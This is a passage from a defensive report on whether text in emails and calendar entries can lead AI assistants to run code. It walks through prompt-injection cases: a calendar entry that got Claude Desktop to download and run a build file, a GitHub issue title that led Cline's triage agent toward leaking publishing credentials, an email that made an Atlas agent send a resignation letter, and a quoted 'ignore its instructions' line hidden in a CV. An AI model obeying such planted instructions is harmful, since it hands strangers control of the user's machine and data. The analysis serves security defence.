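# Should Emails and Calendar Entries Be Able to Trigger Code Execution by AI Assistants?

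## What it means for an email or calendar entry to trigger code

The AI assistants discussed here combine a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a list of tools, such as one that reads mail and one that creates calendar events, and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Many assistants now read their users' mail and calendars. Some also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and whoever controls those commands can generally read, change or delete anything the user can. Strangers can put text into an inbox or calendar, so someone has to decide whether that text may ever trigger a command on the user's machine.

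This discussion uses an invented example throughout. A small firm has an assistant with eight tools: read mail, read calendar, fetch web page, read files, write files, send mail, create event and run shell command. The user types "check my latest events and take care of it". A documented attack on Claude Desktop, covered in the next section, began with a request much like this one. Separately, a colleague emails the assistant to ask it to rerun the monthly report script. Both requests are ordinary, and both could end with code running on the firm's computer.

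### How an assistant works through a request

The application runs the tools, not the model. *How tool use works*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the tool, then sends the model the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The model then either requests another tool or finishes.

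Asked to "check my latest events", the firm's assistant would start by calling the calendar tool. Suppose an entry reads "Send Q3 figures to the accountant", with a note saying which folder holds them. The model may then read the files, write a summary and send an email. This is called tool chaining. The sequence isn't set in advance, because each call depends on the results of earlier ones. Tool chaining accounts for much of an assistant's value. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains that without tools, the model lists steps and the user has to carry them out.

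OpenAI describes the same loop in its coding agent, Codex, where the prompt grows with the conversation and the agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Unless the application trims the conversation, a calendar note from the first call is still in the prompt when the model writes a shell command forty calls later. In Anthropic's format, the tool's result also returns to the model in a message with the user's role. A label marks the block as a tool result, but the model receives the stranger's words and the user's words as parts of one text.

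A tool's risk also depends on where it runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including one for running code, on its own servers. The application runs others, including the shell tool, in the environment its developer has chosen. The firm's shell tool runs on the firm's own computer, which stores its files and saved passwords. This makes it a high-risk tool, meaning one whose misuse does serious or irreversible harm.

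### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Assistants get many of their tools through connectors, which give them access to a service or to the local computer. Developers used to write custom code to connect each assistant to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces this with one common way for assistants to find and call tools. *What is Model Context Protocol?* (Anthropic, 2025) compares it to USB-C, which replaced many incompatible cables. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and other AI providers have since adopted it.

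The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 connectors in Claude's directory by July 2026, and the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These figures come from the protocol's promoters, and downloads don't measure the number of users. Still, adding a ready-made connector now takes seconds, so an owner can give an assistant both a mail tool and a shell tool without ever considering the combination.

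The Model Context Protocol keeps connectors apart from one another. The assistant's application acts as the host and opens a separate client for each server, the program that offers the tools. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is a sensible defence against a connector that tries to read data it shouldn't, but it does little about tool chaining, because the host gathers what the servers return into the context that the model reads. The firm's calendar connector never contacts its shell connector and doesn't need to, because the model reads the calendar connector's output and writes the shell connector's input.

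The draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also leaves open when a tool call should go ahead. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its context and the user's prompts. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but lets each application decide how to implement that check.

### Who can write to an inbox or a calendar

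How safely an assistant can trust a source of text depends on who can write to it, and hardly at all on how it looks. A low-trust channel is a source that people other than the user can write to, such as an inbox, a calendar that accepts invitations, or a public issue tracker where anyone may report a software fault. A messy file of commands that only the user can edit deserves more trust than a well-formatted invitation from a stranger. People tend to judge a source by its appearance, however, and *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) observes that most assume invitations, emails and shared documents are passive content.

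Anyone who has a user's email address can send them mail. It is less obvious that outsiders can also add calendar entries, because a calendar feels like something the user wrote. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Google Calendar can be set to add every invitation automatically, add only those from known senders, or wait until the user responds to the invitation email. Brown University moved its users from the first setting to the known-senders one in 2026. *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (Grossi, 2026) explained to staff that scammers had been getting past the university's mail filters by inserting fake events directly into calendars, often with no accompanying email.

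By default, Google Calendar now adds events automatically only when the user has interacted with the sender before, according to Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company updated in September 2026. Outsiders can still get text to the firm's assistant, however. Google counts as known anyone in the user's contacts, anyone in the same organisation and anyone the user has previously interacted with, which could include a supplier the firm dealt with once, three years ago. A changed setting applies only to new invitations, so old entries stay. An invitation that Google keeps off the calendar still arrives as an email, and the assistant reads both, so the stricter setting moves some of the stranger's text from the calendar to the inbox.

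The text of an invitation can do damage without any code running. Researchers at Miggo Security showed that an attacker could hide instructions in an invitation's text fields. Gemini, Google's assistant, would read these instructions when it reviewed the user's appointments, and they could lead it to recommend a scam website or a fake meeting link. Captain reports that Google has since fixed the flaw.

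### Indirect prompt injection

Miggo's invitation is an example of indirect prompt injection, which is text placed in content a model will read so that the model acts on it as an instruction. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could plant instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. They named email as a delivery route and described a staged version, in which a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The firm's web tool would make that fetch easy.

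Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running "arbitrary code". For a chatbot without tools, this is an analogy in which the model is the computer and English is the programming language. If the model has access to a shell, the text can cause it to run actual code.

Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but this weakness remains. In December 2025 OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, about the defences of its AI browser. In one internal test, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The browser's agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but after scanning the inbox it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. Because OpenAI built the test to find failures, it shows that the attack can work but not how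 often it does. The company then trained the agent against such attacks, but still described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the surname field and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it, the program passes the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

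David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this cure has no counterpart for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, but the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line are both just text from which the model predicts more text.

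Developers can try to create this boundary by wrapping outside content in markers, training models to give priority to genuine instructions, or running a detector over incoming text. David C accepts that marking and similar techniques make attacks harder, but objects that they impose the idea of "data" on a technology that does not distinguish data from instructions. The marker is itself text, and clever wording may overcome the model's training to follow it, whereas a parameterised query works every time, whatever the attacker writes.

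The argument concerns current models and is not a proof. David C writes that prompt injection may "never be totally mitigated", and a different architecture could change this. The argument also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, and the rate could be low. But even a low rate leaves the firm at risk if a stranger can send as many emails as he likes and needs only one success to get shell access.

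### The confused deputy

David C suggests that engineers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority. The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a commercial computing service. The operators gave the compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

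Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's having authority from two sources, its user and its operators, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the operators would give it one for the statistics file, and the compiler would use each for its intended purpose. A user with no capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it.

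The firm's assistant is in a similar position. The user has given it a shell, and a stranger's text may end up determining what it runs there. Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler by finding where it opened the output file and attaching the right authority there. A model has no such place because it produces every call from the whole conversation, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should assume the confusion will sometimes happen and limit the damage, which in the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. He says ordinary software around the model should enforce these limits, and he endorses a rule that a model loses its privileged tools when it reads strangers' mail.

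### Four meanings of "trigger"

A rule such as "emails must never trigger code" is hard to apply because a message can influence what a computer runs to very different degrees. The scale below, devised for this report, has four levels. The last column shows how the colleague's request for the monthly report could fall at any level, depending on how the firm has set up its systems.

| Influence level | What the message does | Everyday example | The monthly report |
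|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its arrival starts a fixed program | A phone chimes when mail comes in | Any mail to a special address starts the script |
| 2 | Its content is data for a fixed program | A calendar takes the date from an invitation and draws the entry | The script reads the month from the subject line |
| 3 | Its content affects which tool the assistant calls, or with what arguments | An assistant reads "can we say Thursday at three?" and creates the event | The assistant reads the mail and calls the shell tool to run the script |
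| 4 | It supplies the code or says where to fetch it | A support email contains a command to paste into the computer, and the assistant runs it | The mail has a "corrected" script attached, and the assistant runs that |

The rule would forbid the chime if it were read at level 1. If it covered only level 4, anyone who sent an email could choose which of the firm's existing scripts to run and on which files. A vendor could truthfully state that incoming mail never starts a program in its product, even if the product could run a command from a stranger's email the next morning, when the user asks for help with the inbox.

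The word "trigger" is misleading, as the user's first request shows. In "check my latest events and take care of it", the user starts the assistant, not the calendar entry. But if the entry contains a command and the assistant runs it, the entry has supplied the code, which is level 4. Asking only what started the assistant would miss this case, which should worry the firm most.

The designer's intention doesn't determine the level either. SQL injection occurs when a program meant to work at level 2 ends up working at level 4, and parameterised queries prevent this. An assistant that summarises mail is also meant to work at level 2. But if the model writing the summary can also call the shell, nothing inside the model keeps the message at that level, so the firm has to treat the channel as level 4 until something outside the model prevents the message from triggering code.

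A higher level gives the sender more control, but the danger also depends on what the code can do. An assistant that may only choose between two harmless reports is at level 3 and can do little damage. A level 1 rule that wipes a test server whenever mail reaches a certain address is dangerous if the address leaks. For the colleague's email, the firm needs to know how much of the command the message determines and what the script can do.

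## Cases in which outside messages reached code execution

In two cases that became public in February 2026, an AI system that could run commands also read text from outsiders. In the first, security researchers put instructions in a calendar entry, and Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, followed them and ran code on the computer. This was only a demonstration, but it closely resembles the small firm's first request. In the second, an unknown attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, after its makers had given shell access to an agent that read bug reports from the public. The attack began with a bug report rather than an email, but it affected real users.

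### A calendar entry that led to code

The browser-security company LayerX reported the calendar case on 9 February 2026 in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. "Remote code execution" means an outsider can run programs on someone else's computer.

The case concerns desktop extensions, MCP connectors that a user installs in Claude Desktop with one click. Installing one feels like adding an extension to Chrome, but a desktop extension runs as an ordinary program, without the sandbox that limits which files, credentials and networks a Chrome extension can reach. LayerX describes this as "full system privileges". *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by Geordie AI, another security vendor, states more exactly that the extension can do whatever the user's own account can do. On the firm's computer, that includes opening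 every client file and using every saved password.

The researchers used one connector that read Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that ran commands on the local computer. They asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude called the calendar tool, which returned an entry whose title suggested a to-do list. Two short instructions in the entry, written in plain English, were to download a software project from a public site and then run its build file, a script that can contain any commands. Claude used Desktop Commander to follow them, and the downloaded code ran. LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared. This is influence level 4, because the entry specified where to get the code.

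The entry had no hidden text or trick wording, so a detector that looks for either would have found nothing. A user could have written the same entry as a reminder and wanted the assistant to run it. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to be about scheduling conflicts. That seems right for most calendar entries, but less so for one that reads as a list of tasks. The assistant failed by carrying out a clear command without establishing that the user had written it.

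LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't say how many times it tried it or which Claude model it used. Its account starts with the entry already on the calendar. A stranger would first have to get it there, and Google's default setting, which adds invitations only from known senders, would stop some attempts.

LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but doesn't explain how it counted them. The attack works only if a user has installed both a connector that brings in outside text and one that runs commands, so the number of people at risk could be far below 10,000.

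The company also calls Google Calendar a "low-risk" connector. That is true of the tool, since reading appointments does little harm on its own, but the calendar is a low-trust channel. A firm that sorted its connectors only by the harm each could do would approve the calendar without further review.

### The severity score and "zero-click"

News coverage featured the flaw's score of 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating the severity of security flaws. The score came from LayerX, the company that discovered the flaw and that sells security products. Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, assigned the score using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

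Geordie AI would put the score between 7.6 and 8.0, which is still serious. It says a 10 requires the worst rating on several factors, and compares the case with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that received the maximum score. Log4Shell let an attacker run code on a vulnerable system by sending it a request, without any action by anyone on the receiving end.

"Zero-click" usually describes an attack in which the victim does nothing. The calendar attack on Claude Desktop depends on several actions by the user. Geordie AI points out that Claude Desktop can't run code as installed. The user must turn on the calendar connector, sign in to Google, separately install a tool that runs commands and give it permission, and then ask Claude to act on the calendar. LayerX's own demonstration began with a user typing a request, although LayerX says the attack "requires no user interaction".

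The term does fit the attacker's message, because the victim never has to open the invitation, follow a link or see the command. The typed request is a weak obstacle, since the user connected the calendar so that the assistant could deal with it. Someone who asks for this every morning will eventually ask while the stranger's entry is there. Once the unusual setup that the attack needs is in place, normal use is enough to trigger it.

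### Whether a standing permission covers the chain

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that the behaviour "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks that a product's designers aim to defend against. It described Claude Desktop's support for MCP as a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment. Users choose which connectors to run and grant them permissions, which determine what the connectors can access.

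An Anthropic spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that a victim would need to have intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". The company advised users to take the same care with these connectors as with any third-party software. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) has the fullest version of the reply, in which the spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, said that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary. She also said that all large language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are working on it.

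The phrase "without prompts" refers to a setting. *Claude Desktop*, an independent guide that its author last checked in May 2026, lists three options for an extension's tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". "Always allow" is a standing permission, which lets a tool run without asking the user each time. LayerX doesn't mention the setting, but a standing permission for Desktop Commander would explain why no confirmation prompt appeared, so the two companies' accounts are compatible.

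LayerX and Anthropic disagree about what the user agreed to. LayerX says calendar data should never pass automatically to a tool that runs commands without "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once". A single consent would meet that standard, and Anthropic says the user gave one.

Suppose the firm's owner gets tired of approving the monthly report script, which she wrote herself. In March she sets the shell tool to "Always allow". In April she connects her calendar, and in May a stranger's invitation arrives with a command in it. She chose to install both connectors and to let the shell run without asking, but she gave that permission with her own script in mind, and the setting applies to commands from any source. She would surely have said no if the software had asked whether text in her calendar could determine what the shell ran.

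Anthropic is right that the user created this situation. Geordie AI compares installing such tools with adding extensions to a code editor, which developers do at their own risk. But to see the danger, the user would have to know that the model can pass a command from one connector to another and can't reliably tell the user's words from a stranger's. Geordie AI, though largely sympathetic to Anthropic, says that users need to see more clearly which combinations of connectors are risky. Anthropic also describes the extensions in its directory as "Anthropic-reviewed", which could reassure people more than it should, because someone reviewing a shell connector can't know which calendar it will be used with.

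A user who gives a tool standing permission to run agrees only by implication to let strangers decide what it runs. That permission is therefore poor evidence that the user consented to outside messages triggering code execution.

### Whether Anthropic could have prevented it

Several people who spoke to CSO Online accepted the facts but disagreed about the remedy. Roy Ben Alta, the chief executive of Oakie.ai and a former director of AI at Meta, said that nobody can "fix" agents' ability to chain actions because that is their purpose. He thought companies should control which extensions their staff install. Geordie AI similarly argues that ending tool chaining would remove the product's main value, that separating privileges would break legitimate work, and that dependable defences against prompt injection don't exist yet.

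But Geordie AI also recommends that a person explicitly authorise every execution of code. That would leave most tool chaining intact, so its three options were not the only ones. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that a confirmation step was missing between the harmless data source and the tool that runs code. He added that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its coding agent, which undercuts the claim that agents have to work this way. The later section on asking the user covers how well confirmation prompts work in practice.

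Paz claimed that competitors handle this better. He told CSO Online that he had tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that all of them asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. The article doesn't describe his tests. OpenAI's own test, in which an email made Atlas's agent send a resignation letter, casts some doubt on the claim. Eyal Arazi, LayerX's head of product strategy, made the more convincing point that most competing agents run in a browser, which isolates them from the operating system. An attacker who takes control of one can still do harm, but can't directly run commands on the computer.

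### Changes to Claude Desktop since the report

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce no fix for this chain up to 12 November, but several changes affect parts of it.

In May 2026 Anthropic let administrators on its Enterprise plan decide which connectors and individual tools each role can use. An administrator could use this to keep shell tools away from staff who handle outside mail. Anthropic also lets organisations set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone, and individual users can't override these settings. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* describes equivalent controls for organisations that run Claude Desktop with models hosted by another company. These controls apply to one tool at a time, so an administrator can require approval for every shell command, but not only for those that follow from a calendar entry.

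Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026), which covers the part of the desktop application that runs Claude Code, lists two smaller changes. Since 5 May, "Always allow" permissions have persisted after a restart and displayed their scope. The display helps users notice old permissions, but a restart no longer clears the ones they miss. On 8 May, Anthropic fixed a fault that had stopped some types of session from enforcing administrators' per-tool rules. Before then, an administrator who had blocked a tool could have wrongly believed it was off everywhere.

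The largest change is where commands run. In January 2026, a month before the LayerX report, Anthropic introduced Cowork, a version of Claude for general office tasks. Anthropic says Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real operating system, to run shell commands and any code Claude writes. In July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, and in September it began merging Cowork with ordinary chat.

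This helps with commands Claude runs through its own shell, but a connector like Desktop Commander is a separate program on the user's computer. agentcontext's *Using Cowork Safely*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice, warns that connectors bundled with plugins run with the user's own permissions and that Cowork doesn't sandbox them. Anthropic says local connectors don't run in cloud sessions, but its *Use Claude Cowork safely* says a cloud session can still work with the user's files, browser and applications through the desktop application. The firm's exposure therefore depends on where each session runs and what the desktop application lets it reach. Administrators can turn off desktop extensions altogether on centrally managed computers.

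This evidence doesn't show whether LayerX's attack still works. Anthropic has released several new models since February, and a newer one might refuse the calendar entry's instructions. Release notes also don't list every change. The firm would have to test its own setup to find out, and one refusal would not guarantee that the model would refuse again.

### An issue title and Cline's publishing credentials

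Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated job that had Claude read and answer each new issue. The job would run for any GitHub user's issue, copying its title directly into Claude's prompt and giving Claude tools for writing files and running shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

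"Zero-click" fits this setup because nobody at Cline needed to type anything. A new issue started the agent (influence level 1), and its title could then specify where the agent should fetch code (level 4).

Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how a stranger could use an issue title to obtain Cline's credentials for publishing its software. Khan, a security researcher, found the problem in late December.

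The attacker would first open an issue and use its title to tell Claude to install a software package. Packages can contain a script that runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it. Khan tested this step on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account and changing only a logging option. Claude installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier as its most powerful.

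At this point the attacker would have had little to steal. The job could read Cline's code, which was already public, and write comments on issues. The only secret it could reach directly was the API key it used to call Claude.

An attacker could get beyond the triage job through GitHub's build cache, where automated jobs store downloaded software for reuse. Jobs that run on a repository's main branch share one cache, even if their developers never set them up to use it. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes older entries once the cache passes its size limit. Since November 2025 it has done this immediately instead of once a day. Code in the triage job could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store altered software under the same names.

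Another job, which published a test version of Cline every night, held publishing credentials and took some of its software from that cache. If the cached software contained the attacker's code, that code would run inside the job and could copy the credentials.

The nightly job's credentials could also be used to publish official releases. Two of the three sites that distribute Cline tie credentials to the publisher, and the same publisher released both the nightly and official versions. The third, the JavaScript registry npm, ties them to the package, and Cline used one package for its nightly and official command-line releases.

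Khan demonstrated only the first step. He worked out the others from Cline's configuration and his earlier research on GitHub's cache, without testing them on Cline. Rizwan later confirmed that every step had been possible.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes.

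### The unauthorised package of 17 February

Eight days later, someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm without the company's permission. The program was identical to the previous release, but the attacker had added one line to the package's settings that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the computer of anyone who installed the update. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

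The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, since one person can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

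The attacker could still publish because Cline's staff, during their clean-up on 9 February, had deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all of its credentials, and corrected itself only after the attack.

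Rizwan calls the added line benign and the effect on users low. Both descriptions are fair, but the outcome for Cline was mild because of what the attacker chose to install. The same line could have installed a program that stole passwords.

Accounts of the incident differ on how the attacker got the credential. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan is less certain that the attacker got in this way. He found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything. The failures showed a telltale sign of Cacheract, a cache-tampering tool he had publicly released. He thinks someone had altered the cache, and he calls the triage agent "the most obvious path" in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. He writes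 that the person who published the package was "presumably" the one who had exploited the flaw.

Rizwan describes the flaw and then the misuse of the credential, but does not identify an issue that carried the injected instructions. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists the case but marks the parties' roles as alleged.

The evidence still points to the triage agent. The firm knows for certain only that the agent offered an open route to the credentials and that an attacker later used one of the credentials that the route exposed. Someone also seems to have tampered with the cache along the route. Prompt injection in an issue title remains the most likely explanation for the theft, but nobody has proved it publicly.

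The case also shows how an attacker can bypass an approval step. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its official releases, but anyone with the credential could publish directly to npm, and the attacker did so. The firm could have the same problem if it required approval for its send-mail tool but left the shell unrestricted, because a shell command could read the saved mail password and send messages without the tool.

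Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It has also replaced its permanent npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. The triage job had already run in a temporary environment with few permissions, but the shared cache undid that protection. The later section on isolated execution covers safer ways to run such agents.

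### Calendar attacks on Gemini

Researchers have also used calendar invitations against Gemini, with different results. In 2025, the security company SafeBreach showed that an invitation could lead Gemini to control devices in the user's home. Miggo Security's attack, described in the previous section, became public in January 2026 and could also expose private data. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* treats LayerX's finding as a similar flaw.

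These attacks began much as LayerX's did but ended differently because the assistants had different tools. Gemini could reach appointments and household devices, so the attackers got private data and control of those devices. Claude Desktop had a connector that ran commands, so the attacker got control of the whole user account. The Gemini cases are influence level 3 because the invitation affected what the assistant did with its existing tools but supplied no code.

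Removing the firm's shell tool would therefore prevent the worst outcome, but an invitation could still lead the assistant to read client files and email them to a stranger.

### Malicious invitations in circulation

Attackers already send malicious calendar invitations in large numbers, though those that security companies describe target people, not assistants. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures from two companies that sell email security. Check Point saw a few thousand such emails in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Sublime Security reported 1,216% more in August than in July, and 1,426% more in the first half of September than in all of August. Sublime's percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts, and both companies benefit from alarm about email, but their separate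 data sets both show a steep rise.

Most of the campaigns that Check Point identified use fake meetings to steal Microsoft passwords. Sublime described one in which the invitation, sent from a Gmail account, led to a web page that offered an installer for ScreenConnect, a legitimate program for controlling computers remotely. The attacker had set it up to take control of the victim's machine. The invitation could lead to code execution only if a person clicked the link and dismissed the browser's warnings. An AI assistant with a web tool, a shell and an instruction to "take care of it" might take the same steps without hesitating. Neither company reports an invitation written to make an assistant do this.

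The figures matter to the firm mainly because they show that strangers can cheaply put text on many calendars. Zorz quotes Mark Morris, a threat detection engineer at Sublime, explaining that mail filters may not stop these invitations because the event can still land on the calendar when a security product quarantines the email. The owner might never see the email, but the firm's assistant would still read the event the next time she asked about her week.

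The table below sets the cases side by side, with a separate row for the part of the Cline case that Khan demonstrated.

| Case | Channel | Tool or access reached | Influence level | Permission in force | Demonstrated or exploited | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, LayerX | Google Calendar entry | Desktop Commander, which runs commands on the user's computer | 4 | Standing permission, according to Anthropic | Demonstrated | Anthropic declined; no fix in its release notes to 12 November 2026 |
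| Cline's triage agent, Khan | GitHub issue title | Shell in an automated job | 4 | Job settings allowed shell use for any GitHub user's issue | First step demonstrated on a copy of the repository | Cline removed the job on 9 February 2026 |
| Cline package of 17 February 2026 | Probably a GitHub issue title | npm publishing credential | 4, if the attacker used the triage agent | Probably the same job settings | Exploited; about 4,000 downloads | Cline revoked the credential and ended its use of permanent ones |
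| Gemini, SafeBreach and Miggo | Google Calendar invitation | Household devices; private data | 3 | Gemini's existing access to the user's calendar and devices | Demonstrated | Google fixed the flaw that Miggo found |

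## Listing channels and tools and finding the paths between them

In both the Claude Desktop and Cline cases, someone could have spotted the danger beforehand by listing the system's tools and comparing them. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every tool the assistant can call, including those built into the application.
2. Mark each tool that can bring in text that outsiders can write.
3. Mark each tool that can lead to code running, either directly or because another program later runs what the tool wrote.
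4. Pair each tool marked in step 2 with each tool marked in step 3. Every pair is a path by which an outsider's text could become running code.

In *MCP Colors*, Willison (2025) describes a similar scheme by Tim Kellogg. Kellogg colours a tool red if it exposes the assistant to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can do something an attacker should never be able to trigger. The assistant then avoids using red and blue tools together. He calls the labelling a chore, but the firm has only eight tools to label.

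| Tool | Brings in outsiders' text | Can lead to code running |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | No |
| Read calendar | Yes | No |
| Fetch web page | Yes | No |
| Read files | Only once outsiders' files are on the disk | No |
| Write files | No | Yes, if another program later runs the file |
| Send mail | No | No |
| Create event | No | No |
| Run shell command | Not in the firm's normal use | Yes, directly |

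Mail, calendar and web are the three low-trust sources, and two tools, the shell and the file-writing tool, can lead to code execution, so there are six paths. LayerX's demonstration used the path from calendar to shell. The three paths through the file-writing tool are slower. For example, an email could lead the assistant to add a line to the monthly report script, but that line would not run until the owner ran the script at the end of the month.

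The number of paths rises to eight once someone saves email attachments to the disk, because reading files then becomes a fourth source of text written by outsiders. If the client folder contains a supplier's document, the owner could ask for a summary of the folder in a session that never touches her inbox, and the assistant would still read the supplier's text.

The shell can also bring in outside text, for example when a command downloads a web page. The table leaves this out because the firm uses its shell for a script that reads the firm's own figures. If the script started collecting prices from a website, the shell would be a source too.

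An attack along a listed path may fail, because the model may refuse the instruction or the application may ask the user first. But the assistant chooses its tools as it goes, so the firm can't dismiss a pair by assuming that nobody would use those two tools together. For this reason, Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, argues that a review must consider every possible combination of tools. Eight tools can form 255 combinations, but the firm doesn't have to check each one, because a combination is dangerous whenever it contains a listed pair and has no path to code execution otherwise. Data theft takes more work to map because it also involves a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends it out.

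### Paths that people miss

Most mistakes in the list come from steps 2 and 3. A source that looks internal can contain text from outsiders. Tessl, a software company, describes an attack disclosed by the security firm Zenity Labs on developers who had connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to Jira, which companies use to track internal tasks. In this case, the company's public support portal copied customers' tickets into Jira, so anyone who could submit a ticket could put text in front of the developer's assistant.

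Tools that write files are easy to underrate because writing a file doesn't run it, but its contents may run later. If the assistant can write to a project folder, it could put a stranger's command in a build file, like the one in LayerX's demonstration, and the command would run when a developer next builds the project. The operating system runs startup scripts when the computer starts or the user logs in, so a command added to one could run the next morning, after the assistant's session has ended and without involving the model.

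Installing a package can run code as well as fetch it, as happened in Khan's test of the Cline attack. A firm that lets its assistant install packages but denies it a general shell has still given it a tool that runs code.

Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes that they consult in later sessions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists stored memory among the ways an injected instruction can reach a model. An assistant might read a stranger's email on Monday, save a line from it as one of the owner's preferences, and act on that line on Thursday. A check of Thursday's session would find no outside text. If the firm added such a memory, it would have five sources and ten paths.

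Events created by another agent cause a similar problem, because the name on the entry is misleading. Suppose a supplier emails a colleague at the firm, whose assistant turns the email into a calendar entry and invites the owner. Google's known-senders setting lets the entry through because it carries the colleague's name and the two work for the same organisation, although the supplier wrote the text. The same problem can arise with only the firm's assistant, if it copies text from a web page into an event one day and reads it back the next. The create-event tool runs no code and is not a source, but it can move a stranger's text to a place where people trust it more. Step 2 therefore has to consider who first wrote the text, since that may not be whoever put it in the calendar.

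### What connectors declare about their own tools

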